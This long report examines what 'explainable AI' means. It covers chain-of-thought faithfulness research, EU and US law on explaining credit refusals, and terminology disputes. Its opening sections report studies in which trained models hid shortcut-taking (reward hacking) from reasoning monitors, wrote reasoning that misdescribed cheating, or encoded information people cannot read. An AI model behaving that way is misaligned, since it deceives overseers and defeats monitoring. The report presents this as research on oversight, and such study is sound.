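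The test combines two of the definitions. The first three steps check whether the answer is sensitive to the hint, and in the last, a reader judges whether the text mentions it. No step examines the model's internals, so a model could get full marks by acknowledging the hint and inventing the rest of its reasoning. The test can also penalize a model unfairly. If a model is unsure of a question and switches from the right answer to one of the three wrong ones for an unrelated reason, it will pick the hinted one about a third of the time and lose marks for not mentioning a hint that had no influence.

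Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on whether the hint is helpful or harmful. Young cites work by Cornish and Rogers, who tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. Its reasoning acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A reader who relied on the reasoning would therefore rarely learn that a hint had helped the model.

### Reasoning and final answers

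Many readers see only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) checked both the reasoning and the answer for mentions of the hint in 10,506 cases that the hint had influenced.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Both reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |

Young found the same pattern. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93 per cent of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. Young describes this as suppression, but the prompts told models to select one answer, so the hint may be missing only because a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. Both measurements also relied on keywords, so a mention does not show that the model admitted to using the hint.

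People who see different parts of a language model's output receive different explanations. A lender's engineer who can read the model's reasoning might discover that a remark in an applicant's file changed the decision, while the applicant, who sees only the final answer, would not.

### When training penalises the reasoning

Training can make written reasoning less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of getting a high score without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

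Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. The 61 per cent refers to how often words connected with shortcuts appeared, and over the same period signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and silent ones rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem was going away. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

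A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up shortcuts or no longer writing about them, and training rewards both equally. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports similar accidents at Anthropic and warns that observers may mistake deliberate misbehaviour for an honest error if the reasoning is misleading. Future models could also learn to write misleading reasoning if developers train them on earlier models' reasoning.

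Reasoning can become misleading even when nobody penalises its content. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training models with a common penalty for drifting too far from their earlier behaviour. The models learned to cheat, but their reasoning described real attempts to solve the problem, perhaps because openly discussing cheating would have departed further from what they used to write.

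### Written reasoning as evidence

Written reasoning can still be useful when it is incomplete. Young credits Baker and colleagues with separating two standards. The strict one requires written reasoning to mirror the internal computation exactly, while the looser one requires only that it correlate with the behaviour people are worried about. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* supports the looser standard. The researchers had GPT-4o read the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, as it worked on programming tasks. They found that this can reveal shortcuts far more effectively than watching o3-mini's actions and outputs alone.

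At the end of Google's accidental run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. A monitor therefore learns much more from finding an admission in the reasoning than from finding none, especially if training may have discouraged admissions.

The case for relying on written reasoning is stronger when a task is too hard for the model to do without it. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes each word. If a problem needs a long series of intermediate results, the model has to write some of them down and use them later, so the text becomes part of the computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59 without writing any steps, so it can get the answer even if its account of how it did the sum is false. Similarly, in the tests described above, a model can copy a hinted answer without writing anything about the hint. Those tests may therefore underestimate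 how faithful written reasoning is on harder tasks.

Researchers can check whether a model needs its written reasoning by altering that reasoning and looking at the answer. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues truncated or paraphrased Claude models' reasoning, or inserted mistakes into it. If an inserted mistake carries through to the answer, the model was using that part of the text. Lanham and colleagues found that the effect of these changes varied substantially from task to task, so a result on one kind of problem is weak evidence about another.

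A model may also depend on its reasoning in a way a reader wouldn't expect. Young reports that Roger and Greenblatt showed that language models can use their written reasoning to encode information in a form that people can't interpret. Someone who showed that an answer depended on such reasoning would have found part of the mechanism without understanding it.

### What would make the text an explanation

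Under the mechanism definition, a model's text explains its answer only if it describes steps that produced the answer. One way to ensure this is to compute the answer from the text itself. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model only translates a question into a program, and a conventional solver, such as a Python interpreter, runs the program to get the answer. Anyone who reads the program can see how it leads to the answer, but they can't see from it why the model translated the question as it did. The method also works only for questions that can be expressed as programs.

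Under the sensitivity definition, the text must correctly describe what would happen if the input changed. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests this by having a model propose an edit to the input that would reverse its own prediction. The proposal is faithful if the edit reverses the prediction. The study also measures how small the edit is and how much it overlaps with the evidence people had marked as relevant. Similarly, if a lender's language model tells an applicant that owing £4,000 less would have won her the loan, the lender can check this by resubmitting her application with that change. The explanation can meet this definition whether the figure came from information about the model's own workings or from a lucky guess, but a lucky guess gives little reason to trust the model's next explanation.

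Under the audience definition, the text must help particular readers understand the thing they asked about. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* provides some encouraging evidence that self-explanations help both people and language models predict a model's answers to changed questions. The explanations also made observers less likely to assume that the model would repeat its original answer, particularly when that answer was wrong. People also became more confident in their predictions. However, the size of the benefit depended on how the researchers changed the questions and on who was predicting.

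Moshkovitz and colleagues note that an explanation can be correct but too coarse to provide meaningful insight. For example, if the lender's model gives "because of your finances" as the reason for refusing an applicant, that may be true, but she won't know whether to pay down her debt or wait for the late payment to drop off her record.

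## What laws and standards require of an explanation

A loan applicant who is told only "because of your finances" can demand a better answer under several laws. But lawmakers and standards bodies have not agreed on one definition of an explanation, and some official texts combine two or three.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) controls how organisations use personal data. Article 15(1)(h) gives people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading case on that phrase is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

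### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of its assessment. The firm went to court, claiming that a trade secret excused it from telling her anything more.

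In 2019, the Austrian court found that the firm had broken the law by not telling CK enough to understand how it had arrived at her score. The firm had given her the score and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic facts about her equally. It provided nothing further, but the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the firm had already done enough. There were also signs that the firm's account was false. The score it had shown CK indicated very good credit, but the actual assessment treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

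CK challenged the council's decision, and a Vienna court asked an expert what the firm would have to disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data would have received the same value. To let her check this information, the firm would also have to list the scores the same method had produced in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice, in essence, whether people can demand an exhaustive explanation of how an organisation actually used their data to reach a result.

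The Court held that people affected by a decision can demand an explanation, but that a formula or a detailed description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough. It added that a system's complexity does not excuse an organisation from explaining its decisions. The Court's requirements draw on all three definitions of "explainable".

| What the Court wrote about | Key words | Closest definition |
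|---|---|---|
| The content of the explanation | "the procedure and principles actually applied" | Mechanism |
| One way to inform the person | how far "a variation in the personal data" would have changed the result | Sensitivity |
| The form of the explanation | "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible" | Audience |

The judges reached this mixture partly by comparing translations of the GDPR. The English text has "logic" where the Czech has a word for "procedure" and the Polish a word for "principles". The word used for "meaningful" is closer to "useful" in Dutch and to "relevant" in Romanian. The Court decided that these meanings complement one another, so it did not have to choose between them.

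### Whether the requirements conflict

The requirements can conflict if "procedure" means the steps a program runs. Suppose the lender in the original loan example tells the refused applicant that she would have got the loan if her debt had been low. This follows the Court's suggestion about variations in personal data. But it is true of all three versions of the program, so she can't learn from it which procedure the lender applied.

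A less literal reading removes this conflict. The lender could describe its procedure as refusing people who have both a late payment and high debt, which is true of all three programs. The Court's rejection of step-by-step descriptions supports this reading. The Court also wrote only that a national court "could" find a statement about variations sufficiently transparent and intelligible. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), likewise presents such a statement as a way to meet those two requirements. The statement may not satisfy the requirement to explain the procedure, so a cautious lender would give the applicant both the rule and the change that would have helped her.

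This is harder for a lender that uses a large neural network, because there may be no short rule that describes the network accurately. The lender could write a simplified summary, but the word "actually" is a reason to reject a summary that is sometimes wrong. The lender also cannot use complexity as an excuse, so it has a legal reason to prefer a simpler model, although the Court did not forbid complex ones.

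The Court also considered the purpose of the right, reasoning that people need to understand a decision to contest it. If the late payment in the applicant's file belongs to another customer with the same name, a letter advising her to reduce her debt won't help her discover the mistake. The Court therefore required that people be able to understand which of their data the system used, and noted that they have a separate right to see and check those data.

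The Court did not adopt the expert's list or require that CK be able to test the firm's explanation against other people's scores. If a firm believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. A judge might therefore read the formula while the customer gets a summary, but the customer would then depend on someone else to check that the summary matches the formula.

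### Later cases

In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000, according to Enforcement Tracker's *ETid 2892* (2025). Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information* (2025) reports that the company's algorithms had rejected credit card applications from people with good credit, and that the company failed to explain the rejections adequately when the applicants asked. A company that gives almost no reasons breaches the right under any of the three definitions, so this case doesn't help choose between them.

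A German court required more detail from the credit agency SCHUFA. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that in November 2025 an administrative court in Wiesbaden ruled in the case of a consumer who had a score of 85.96 per cent and whose loan application had failed. The court found that SCHUFA's generic explanations were not enough and that it should have explained the specific factors and weights behind the score. Weights are closer to a feature attribution than to the statement about variations that the Court of Justice had suggested. The consumer could learn from them what mattered most to his score but, as in the example of the two lenders with identical Shapley values, might not learn what he would have to change.

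The GDPR right also depends on whether there was an automated decision. According to the headnote published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), a Bavarian court held that a firm need not explain its scoring logic unless the case involves an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The court also allowed the firm to keep its algorithm secret, which is hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's ruling unless the Bavarian court first weighed the secret against the customer's interests.

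In 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The ruling largely rejected the argument that credit agencies only produce scores and banks make the decisions. Courts still have to decide how much reliance is enough. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes a March 2025 ruling in which a Bamberg court inferred the score's decisive role from its commercial use and letters from banks, although the score need not have been the only reason for a decision. Two people refused by the same bank could therefore have different rights, depending on how much its staff relied on their scores.

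### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers explanation in two articles with different audiences. *Article 13* requires developers to make high-risk AI systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them, which the Act calls deployers, to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". This version of the audience definition specifies both the audience and what it should be able to do. A software company that sells a loan program to a lender owes this duty to the lender, not to the lender's customers.

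Developers must also supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". Completeness can conflict with conciseness, as it did with the eight-input formula for apartment prices. The instructions must describe a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so Article 13 does not seem to require every system to have that ability.

Some engineers treat explanation tools as a way to comply. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* advises that these tools directly provide information relevant to explaining an output. But deployers may not be able to interpret that information, and untrained loan officers are unlikely to interpret it better than the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' survey did.

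Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision-making procedure and the main elements of the resulting decision. They have this right when the deployer bases the decision on the system's output and it seriously affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as assessing creditworthiness, except those concerning critical infrastructure.

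Article 86 is broader than the GDPR right in that it can apply when a human makes the final decision. But it applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right. AlgoSoc argues that it therefore "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. An applicant refused by the loan program alone should rely on the GDPR, but she may need Article 86 if a loan officer considered the program's recommendation and then decided.

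A lender might satisfy the words of Article 86 by writing, "Our program rated you as high risk, and the loan officer agreed because of your late payment and your debt." This covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't describe the program's procedure or show what would have changed its rating. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that lenders should have to do more and meet the standard from *Dun & Bradstreet* here too, because both laws use the word "meaningful" and both aim to help people use their other rights. The argument about purpose is reasonable, but Article 86 omits the phrase "the logic involved", on which much of the Court's ruling depended.

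### Which duties apply in December 2026

Shortly before the AI Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, the EU postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Article 13 is among the postponed rules, so as of December 2026 nobody has to comply with it yet. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the same dates.

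The Omnibus does not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter. On its face, the article has applied since 2 August 2026, the date the Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025) gave consumers before the change. But the right exists only for high-risk systems, and most of the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

Another provision of the Omnibus weakens the right. If a high-risk system was already on the market before its chapter of rules starts to apply, the Act covers the organisations that build and use it only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Read literally, this exempts any loan program now in use. A court could read the exemption more narrowly, because the EU justified it partly as giving developers more time, whereas Article 86 binds deployers. Until one does, an applicant would be unwise to rely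 on Article 86 alone.

Companies also lack technical standards that would show them how to comply. The Act presumes that a high-risk system meets its requirements if it conforms to official European standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

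### American and international definitions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Phillips and colleagues at the institute proposed these principles:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the people it is intended for can understand the explanation.
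- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how the system works.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output.

A system could satisfy the "explanation" principle with reasons that are false or impossible to follow, because other principles cover truth and understanding. The "meaningful" principle matches the audience-relative sense of "explainable", and "explanation accuracy" requires faithfulness. The "knowledge limits" principle is useful but has little to do with explanation, since a black box could satisfy it by giving no answer in unfamiliar cases, without explaining anything.

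The same year, NIST published David Broniatowski's *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, which gives "explanation" a narrower meaning. For Broniatowski, an explanation accurately describes the mechanism that led to an output, often to help improve the system. An interpretation relates the output to the system's purpose and to the user's goals and values. In the loan example, the program's log would be an explanation. A statement that the applicant was too risky to lend to, but could improve her chances by paying down her debt, would be an interpretation. NIST adopted a similar distinction in its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023).

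If the letter helps the applicant understand her refusal, an engineer following NIST could therefore call it a meaningful explanation under the four principles but mainly an interpretation under Broniatowski's terms.

International standards also vary. The standards bodies ISO and IEC define explainability in ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) as a system's ability to express the important factors influencing its results in a way that humans can understand. Identifying these factors is close to the sensitivity definition, although a factor could also be an internal step. The definition also includes an audience, but doesn't specify which humans must be able to understand. An earlier ISO/IEC report on testing AI, TR 29119-11 (2020), defined explainability as the level of understanding of how a system reached a given result. It used "interpretability" for understanding how the underlying technology works,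 which is closer to what Broniatowski calls explanation.

### American rules on refusing credit

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before researchers studied explainable AI. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific main reasons or tell her how to get them. It can't just say that her score was too low.

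The official commentary on the regulation requires the reasons to be faithful, in that they must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that she had lived at her address for too short a time.

The commentary also suggests ways to choose the principal reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who barely passed, or with the average among all applicants. The choice of baseline can change the order of the reasons, and it also affects Shapley values.

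| Factor | Applicant | Average among those who just passed | Average among all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 10 | 20 | 16 |
| Debt | 15 | 21 | 26 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant falls short by 10 points on her payment record and 6 on her debt, so her payment record comes first. Compared with all applicants, she falls short by 6 and 11, so her debt comes first. With two factors, the lender would probably list both. With 30, the method could determine which factors she hears about, because the commentary discourages lenders from listing more than four reasons.

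### Three documents for one refusal

Suppose the lender in the original loan example operates in both Europe and the United States. It refuses an applicant with a late payment and high debt, and its staff draft three documents:

1. The program's code and its log: "L = 1, D = 1, refuse".
2. A notice: "Principal reasons: late payment on your record; debt too high."
3. A letter: "We refuse people who have both a late payment and high debt. Either alone would have been acceptable, so you would have got the loan if your debt had been low."

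The table gives the most likely result for each document, although no court has ruled on these examples.

| Document | GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet* | Regulation B | "Explanation" in Broniatowski's sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and log | Fails, because most applicants could not follow it | Probably fails, because it does not state the reasons in words | Passes |
| Notice | Probably fails, because it does not say how the lender combined the two facts | Passes | Fails |
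| Letter | Probably passes | Probably passes | Passes only in part, because it gives the rule but not the steps |

The notice is the clearest example of a document that complies with one law and probably breaches another. The lender that refuses applicants with either problem and the lender that refuses only those with both could send the same notice. It would be truthful in each case, but the applicant couldn't learn from it whether paying off her debt would be enough.

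The letter does well because the program is simple enough for one sentence to give the rule, the relevant change and an account most people can follow. With a large network, the lender might have to write a separate document for each of the three laws. None of those documents would satisfy Article 13 either, because it requires instructions for the lender's own staff, including how accurate the system is and when it may fail. A refused applicant may have no use for that information.

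### Whether the law should leave the term open

There is a good case against writing a single definition into law, because a refused borrower, a doctor checking a diagnosis and an engineer repairing a fault need different explanations. BEUC regards the separate rights in the GDPR, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, as "complementary safeguards" suited to different risks. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the Court also accepted that "logic" can cover many ways of using data. If the GDPR had defined an explanation as a complete account of the mechanism, CK might have received a formula she could not use. If it had required only a counterfactual, the firm could have told her what would have changed her score without telling her how it had used her data.

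The objection is that firms can choose the least demanding interpretation. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had weighted some facts equally, and Vienna's council accepted this explanation even after a court had found it inadequate. CK waited more than five years after that judgment for the Court of Justice to clarify what the firm had to tell her, and few people would go to court for so long over a €10 phone contract. SCHUFA also relied on generic explanations until a consumer challenged them. BEUC warns that without guidelines, Article 86 could become "a purely formal obligation".

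Regulation B takes the opposite approach. Its commentary is precise enough for lenders to comply cheaply and for regulators to check that they have, but it lets lenders omit what a refused applicant may most want to know. Greater precision therefore protects people only if the law specifies something they can use. The Court of Justice came close to this when it tied the GDPR right to people's ability to contest a decision, but it did not require organisations to test whether the people who receive their explanations can do so.

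## Errors caused by mixing the definitions, and proposed repairs

European law does not require a lender to test whether people understand its explanations, so the lender can call its program explainable without saying what that means. Its engineer may mean that she has computed SHAP scores, while a customer may think she means that the lender knows how the program reaches its decisions.

### How the word changes meaning in an argument

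Someone who moves from the engineer's meaning to the customer's is relying on an argument like this:

1. We can compute attribution scores for this model, so it is explainable.
2. If a model is explainable, we know how it works.
3. So we know how this model works.

The argument equivocates on "explainable", which has roughly the sense of the sensitivity definition in the first premise and the sense of the mechanism definition in the second. Under the sensitivity definition, the second premise is false. The three versions of the loan program have the same Shapley values, so no one can tell from the scores which version the lender runs. The first premise is false under the mechanism definition, because a score for each input is not a list of steps. It is doubtful even under the sensitivity definition, since the impossibility theorem shows that such scores can fail to reveal how the output responds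 to a small change.

The same mistake can lead to the opposite conclusion. Even if nobody understands a lender's neural network, the lender can test whether a lower debt would have changed an applicant's result by running her application again with that debt. But if it calls the network unexplainable because nobody understands it, it might wrongly conclude that it can't tell her what would have changed her result.

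Mixing the definitions can also cause disputes in which nobody is wrong about the facts. Researchers disagree about whether neural networks are explainable, and Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, attribute much of this to the different types of explanation that people expect. Someone who only wants to know which inputs mattered can count a network as explainable, while someone who wants to know how the network used them may not.

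Afroogh and colleagues argue that explaining complex models involves a paradox, because deep explanations are faithful but too complicated for most users, while superficial ones are easy to follow but inaccurate. This is a fair warning about explanations of how a network works, but a question about sensitivity can have a short, true answer however complicated the model is. If the lender resubmits an application with £4,000 less debt and the program accepts it, one sentence can accurately report that result to the applicant.

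### Whether explainability costs accuracy

Many writers assume that making a model explainable requires giving up some accuracy. Rogha (2023), in *Explain to Decide*, writes that recent models have improved in performance by becoming more complex, which makes them less transparent. Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms?* describes a trade-off between performance, cost and interpretability, meaning how easy it is to identify why an algorithm behaves in a certain way. Whether explainability requires giving up accuracy depends on the definition of "explainable".

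Under the mechanism definition, a lender might have to choose a model that people can read. Let *F* be all the models it could train and *R* the readable ones. Because *R* is part of *F*,

lowest error in *R* ≥ lowest error in *F*

The two sides can be equal, so this doesn't prove that requiring readability reduces accuracy. The size of any gap depends on the data, and Rudin found little difference between algorithms in her work on New York's electrical grid. Training also doesn't always find the best model in *F*, so a lender's readable model may be more accurate than its black box.

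The gap also depends on which kind of readable model the lender tries. Suppose the right policy is to refuse anyone whose debts exceed their income. A formula that subtracts debts from income expresses this policy exactly and is easy to read, but a decision tree that compares one input at a time with a fixed number can only approximate it with a long list of rules. Sheh and Monteath give a geometric version of this example and judge such rules to be as uninformative to a person as a neural network's weights.

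Under the sensitivity definition, explaining a model need not make it less accurate. A lender that tests a finished model by changing its inputs leaves every parameter as it was, so the model still makes the same predictions. The tests do take computing time. Accuracy might fall if the lender also had to make the model more stable, so that its advice held for a range of debts.

Under the audience definition, whether a model has to be changed to make it explainable depends on what the audience has to understand. A lender can write to an applicant to explain one refusal without changing its model. If applicants had to be able to predict every decision, the lender would probably need a very simple model.

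Suppose a black box misclassifies 800 of 10,000 loan applicants and the best readable model misclassifies 850. The 50 extra errors give the lender a reason to keep the black box, but no reason to withhold a counterfactual explanation from an applicant, since it can provide one without switching models. If the lender cites the trade-off between accuracy and explainability to justify giving no explanation, it wrongly assumes that every explanation requires the loss of accuracy that comes with meeting the mechanism definition.

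Afroogh and colleagues make a related claim, that nobody would need explanations from a system that was always right. This is plausible if explanations only help users decide when to trust a system, the purpose Afroogh and colleagues focus on. But if a program predicted loan defaults perfectly, a refused applicant would still want to know whether paying down her debt would get her the loan.

### What research papers define and test

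Moshkovitz and colleagues studied how often researchers state what they mean. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 recent explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences.

| What the paper claimed to contain | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A new method | 77% |
| A test of faithfulness | 56% |
| A new way to measure explanations | 17% |
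| A formal definition of its objective | 11% |
| A user study | 11% |

The low figure for definitions is good evidence that the field concentrates on methods, but weaker evidence of confusion. The question covered only mathematical definitions, so a paper with a clear definition in words would count as having none, even though Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that a definition need not be purely mathematical. They also checked only 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88 per cent of them. If the model was wrong about one answer in eight, the true figure could be far from 11 per cent.

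The figure for faithfulness is also ambiguous, because researchers test faithfulness in different ways. Some scramble the model's parameters to see whether the explanation changes. Others alter the inputs that the explanation ranked highest, or retrain the model without them. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that these tests measure different things, so a method can pass one and fail another. In their view, this has prolonged disputes such as the one over "attention", the weights that set how much a language model draws on each earlier word. Researchers have argued both that these weights are not an explanation and that they can be.

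Estimates of how often researchers involve people in evaluating explanations vary widely. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, started with 18,254 papers that used words related to explainability and found only 253 with terms suggesting that people had helped to evaluate a technique. The share seems to be higher in medicine. According to *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging Faces Validation Gap*, 104 of 371 publications on cancer imaging had experts or users assess the explanations, only 10 used quantitative measures, and 178 included no validation.

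In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 20 wanted explanations to increase trust, 20 to find patterns in data and 18 to debug models. Only three mentioned complying with regulations. Respondents could choose several answers to most questions.

- Eighteen had picked a method because it was easy to use or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and ten because rigorous research supported it.
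- Fifteen checked explanations against expert knowledge, 12 used quantitative measures and four ran user studies.
- Eight had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.
- Fifteen did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 15 had difficulty explaining the results to end users.

Comparing an explanation with expert knowledge can itself confuse whether the stated reason is sensible with whether the program used it. A loan officer expects late payments to matter, so she may approve an explanation that attributes a refusal to a late payment even if the program relied on the applicant's postcode.

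In 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, reported similar problems in a review of research on recommender systems, which suggest products or films. Researchers described explainability in varying ways and did not clearly distinguish it from interpretability. CSET sorted their descriptions into four kinds: those that relied on other principles, those about technical implementation, those about giving a rationale for a recommendation, and those about intended outcomes. Technical descriptions are the closest to the mechanism definition, while descriptions of intended outcomes may not specify what an explanation has to contain.

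CSET also found that researchers tested whether a system met their own specifications far more often than whether it worked as intended in the real world. Werner (2025) reports in *Report Finds Gaps in AI Explainability Testing, Calls for Stronger Evaluation Standards* that 88 per cent of the papers used case studies and 63 per cent compared systems, but only 19 per cent surveyed people and 4 per cent tested a system in operation. A film service might meet its specifications by showing "because you watched *Alien*" whenever its designers intended, even if nobody found the message useful. CSET cautions that more work is needed to tell whether the results apply to other areas of research.

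### Giving each meaning its own word

One proposed repair is to give "explainability" and "interpretability" different meanings. Several writers have done this, but they disagree about which word should mean what. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* links interpretability to how a model made a decision and explainability to why. Rogha does the reverse. Broniatowski's report for NIST (2021) also reserves "explanation" for the mechanism, whereas projectvail, in *Building a Vocabulary for AI Assurance*, switches from "explainability" to "interpretability" for questions about internal processes.

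| Source | Explainability or explanation | Interpretability or interpretation | Word closest to the mechanism definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Comprehensive Perspective* | Why the model made a decision | How it made the decision | Interpretability |
| Rogha | How: the procedures inside the model | Why: the relationship between inputs and outputs | Explainability |
| NIST (Broniatowski) | The mechanism that led to the output | What the output means for the system's purpose and the user's goals | Explanation |
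| Afroogh and colleagues | Making decisions understandable to end users, often through a second model | How the model works from the inside out | Interpretation |
| projectvail | Reasons for the model's behaviour | The internal processes behind it | Interpretability |

These assignments contradict one another. If the lender keeps its code secret but an outsider has tested every input, the program is interpretable but not explainable under Rogha's usage. Under the usage in *A Comprehensive Perspective*, it would be closer to explainable but not interpretable. A regulator who read "our program is explainable" would need to know which definition the lender had used.

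Definitions are sometimes inconsistent within a single publication. Rogha concludes that explainability answers "how?" just after citing earlier work that defines an explanation as an answer to a "why" question. *A Comprehensive Perspective* also defines interpretability as the ability to present a model's behaviour in terms people can easily understand, which is closer to the audience definition than to an account of how the model works.

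Writers also disagree about how interpretability and explainability are related. Zhong finds that some hold that interpretable models explain their outputs by default, while others hold that explainable models are interpretable but some interpretable models give no valid explanation. On the first view, no model of that last kind can exist. *Beyond Accuracy, SHAP, and Anchors* (2025) uses "explainability" for what procedures do when they give users explanations, not for a built-in property of a model. On that usage, it would be a mistake to call the loan program itself explainable.

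Even an agreed glossary could not distinguish three definitions with two words, and a single umbrella word would distinguish none of them. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a paper that uses "intelligibility" to cover understandable, interpretable and explainable systems without preferring one definition. This is convenient for a general discussion, but a lender that called its program "intelligible" would tell the applicant no more than before.

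A glossary helps within one document. Afroogh and colleagues offer their definitions as provisional and only for their own paper, and this report does much the same with its three. Readers still have to remember the definitions, and may forget them when quoting a sentence elsewhere.

### Describing the source, depth and scope

Sheh and Monteath propose describing an explanation along three dimensions:

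- Source is where the information came from. An introspective explanation comes from the process that made the decision. A post-hoc rationalisation comes from elsewhere, such as a second program that watches the first.
- Depth is how far back the explanation goes. An attribute explanation covers the inputs, and may say only which ones mattered (attribute identity) or also how the model used them (attribute use). A model explanation adds how the model came from its training data and background knowledge.
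- Scope is what the explanation is about. A justification concerns a particular decision or group of decisions, and a teaching explanation concerns the model's behaviour more generally.

The loan case shows what these labels can distinguish.

| Explanation of the refusal | Source | Depth | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The program read L, which was 1, then D, which was 1, and refused" | Introspective | Attribute use | Justification |
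| "Late payment 0.5, debt 0.5" (Shapley values) | Post-hoc | Attribute identity | Justification |
| "With low debt, you would have got the loan" (found by rerunning the program) | Post-hoc | Attribute use | Unclear |

This vocabulary exposes the equivocation. An engineer who says "we have post-hoc explanations of attribute identity" can hardly add "so we know how the model works". The vocabulary also helps with the two lenders that have the same Shapley values. Those values show only which problems mattered, so an applicant who knows the vocabulary would think to ask how each lender combines the problems.

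The scope of the last explanation is unclear. It concerns one refusal, which should make it a justification, but Sheh and Monteath list a very similar question under teaching, namely how far someone would have to move an input to change the decision. They also mix up their own labels when they discuss legal compliance, treating "model" as a scope and "justification" as a depth. A lender's staff would probably make similar mistakes.

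More seriously, none of the dimensions covers the audience. Sheh and Monteath left out presentation because other researchers had studied it. So the program's log and a plain-English translation of it get the same three labels, even though most applicants could understand only the translation. The lender would have to add the audience as a fourth item.

Sheh and Monteath also assume that only one explanation truly matches a system's decision process, at least at a given level of abstraction. Méloux and colleagues later found in experiments that many accounts of one small network passed the same tests, which casts doubt on this assumption. Sheh and Monteath's paper dates from 2018, so it doesn't cover most of the research on circuits, or language models that explain themselves.

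### Separating five capacities

Zhong replaces the general question of whether a system is explainable with five narrower ones. The table applies each definition to the refused loan.

| Capacity | What to ask the lender |
|---|---|
| Interpretability of data | Can staff tell what counts as "high debt" and where the late payment came from? |
| Interpretability of a model | Can an engineer follow the checks that led to the refusal? |
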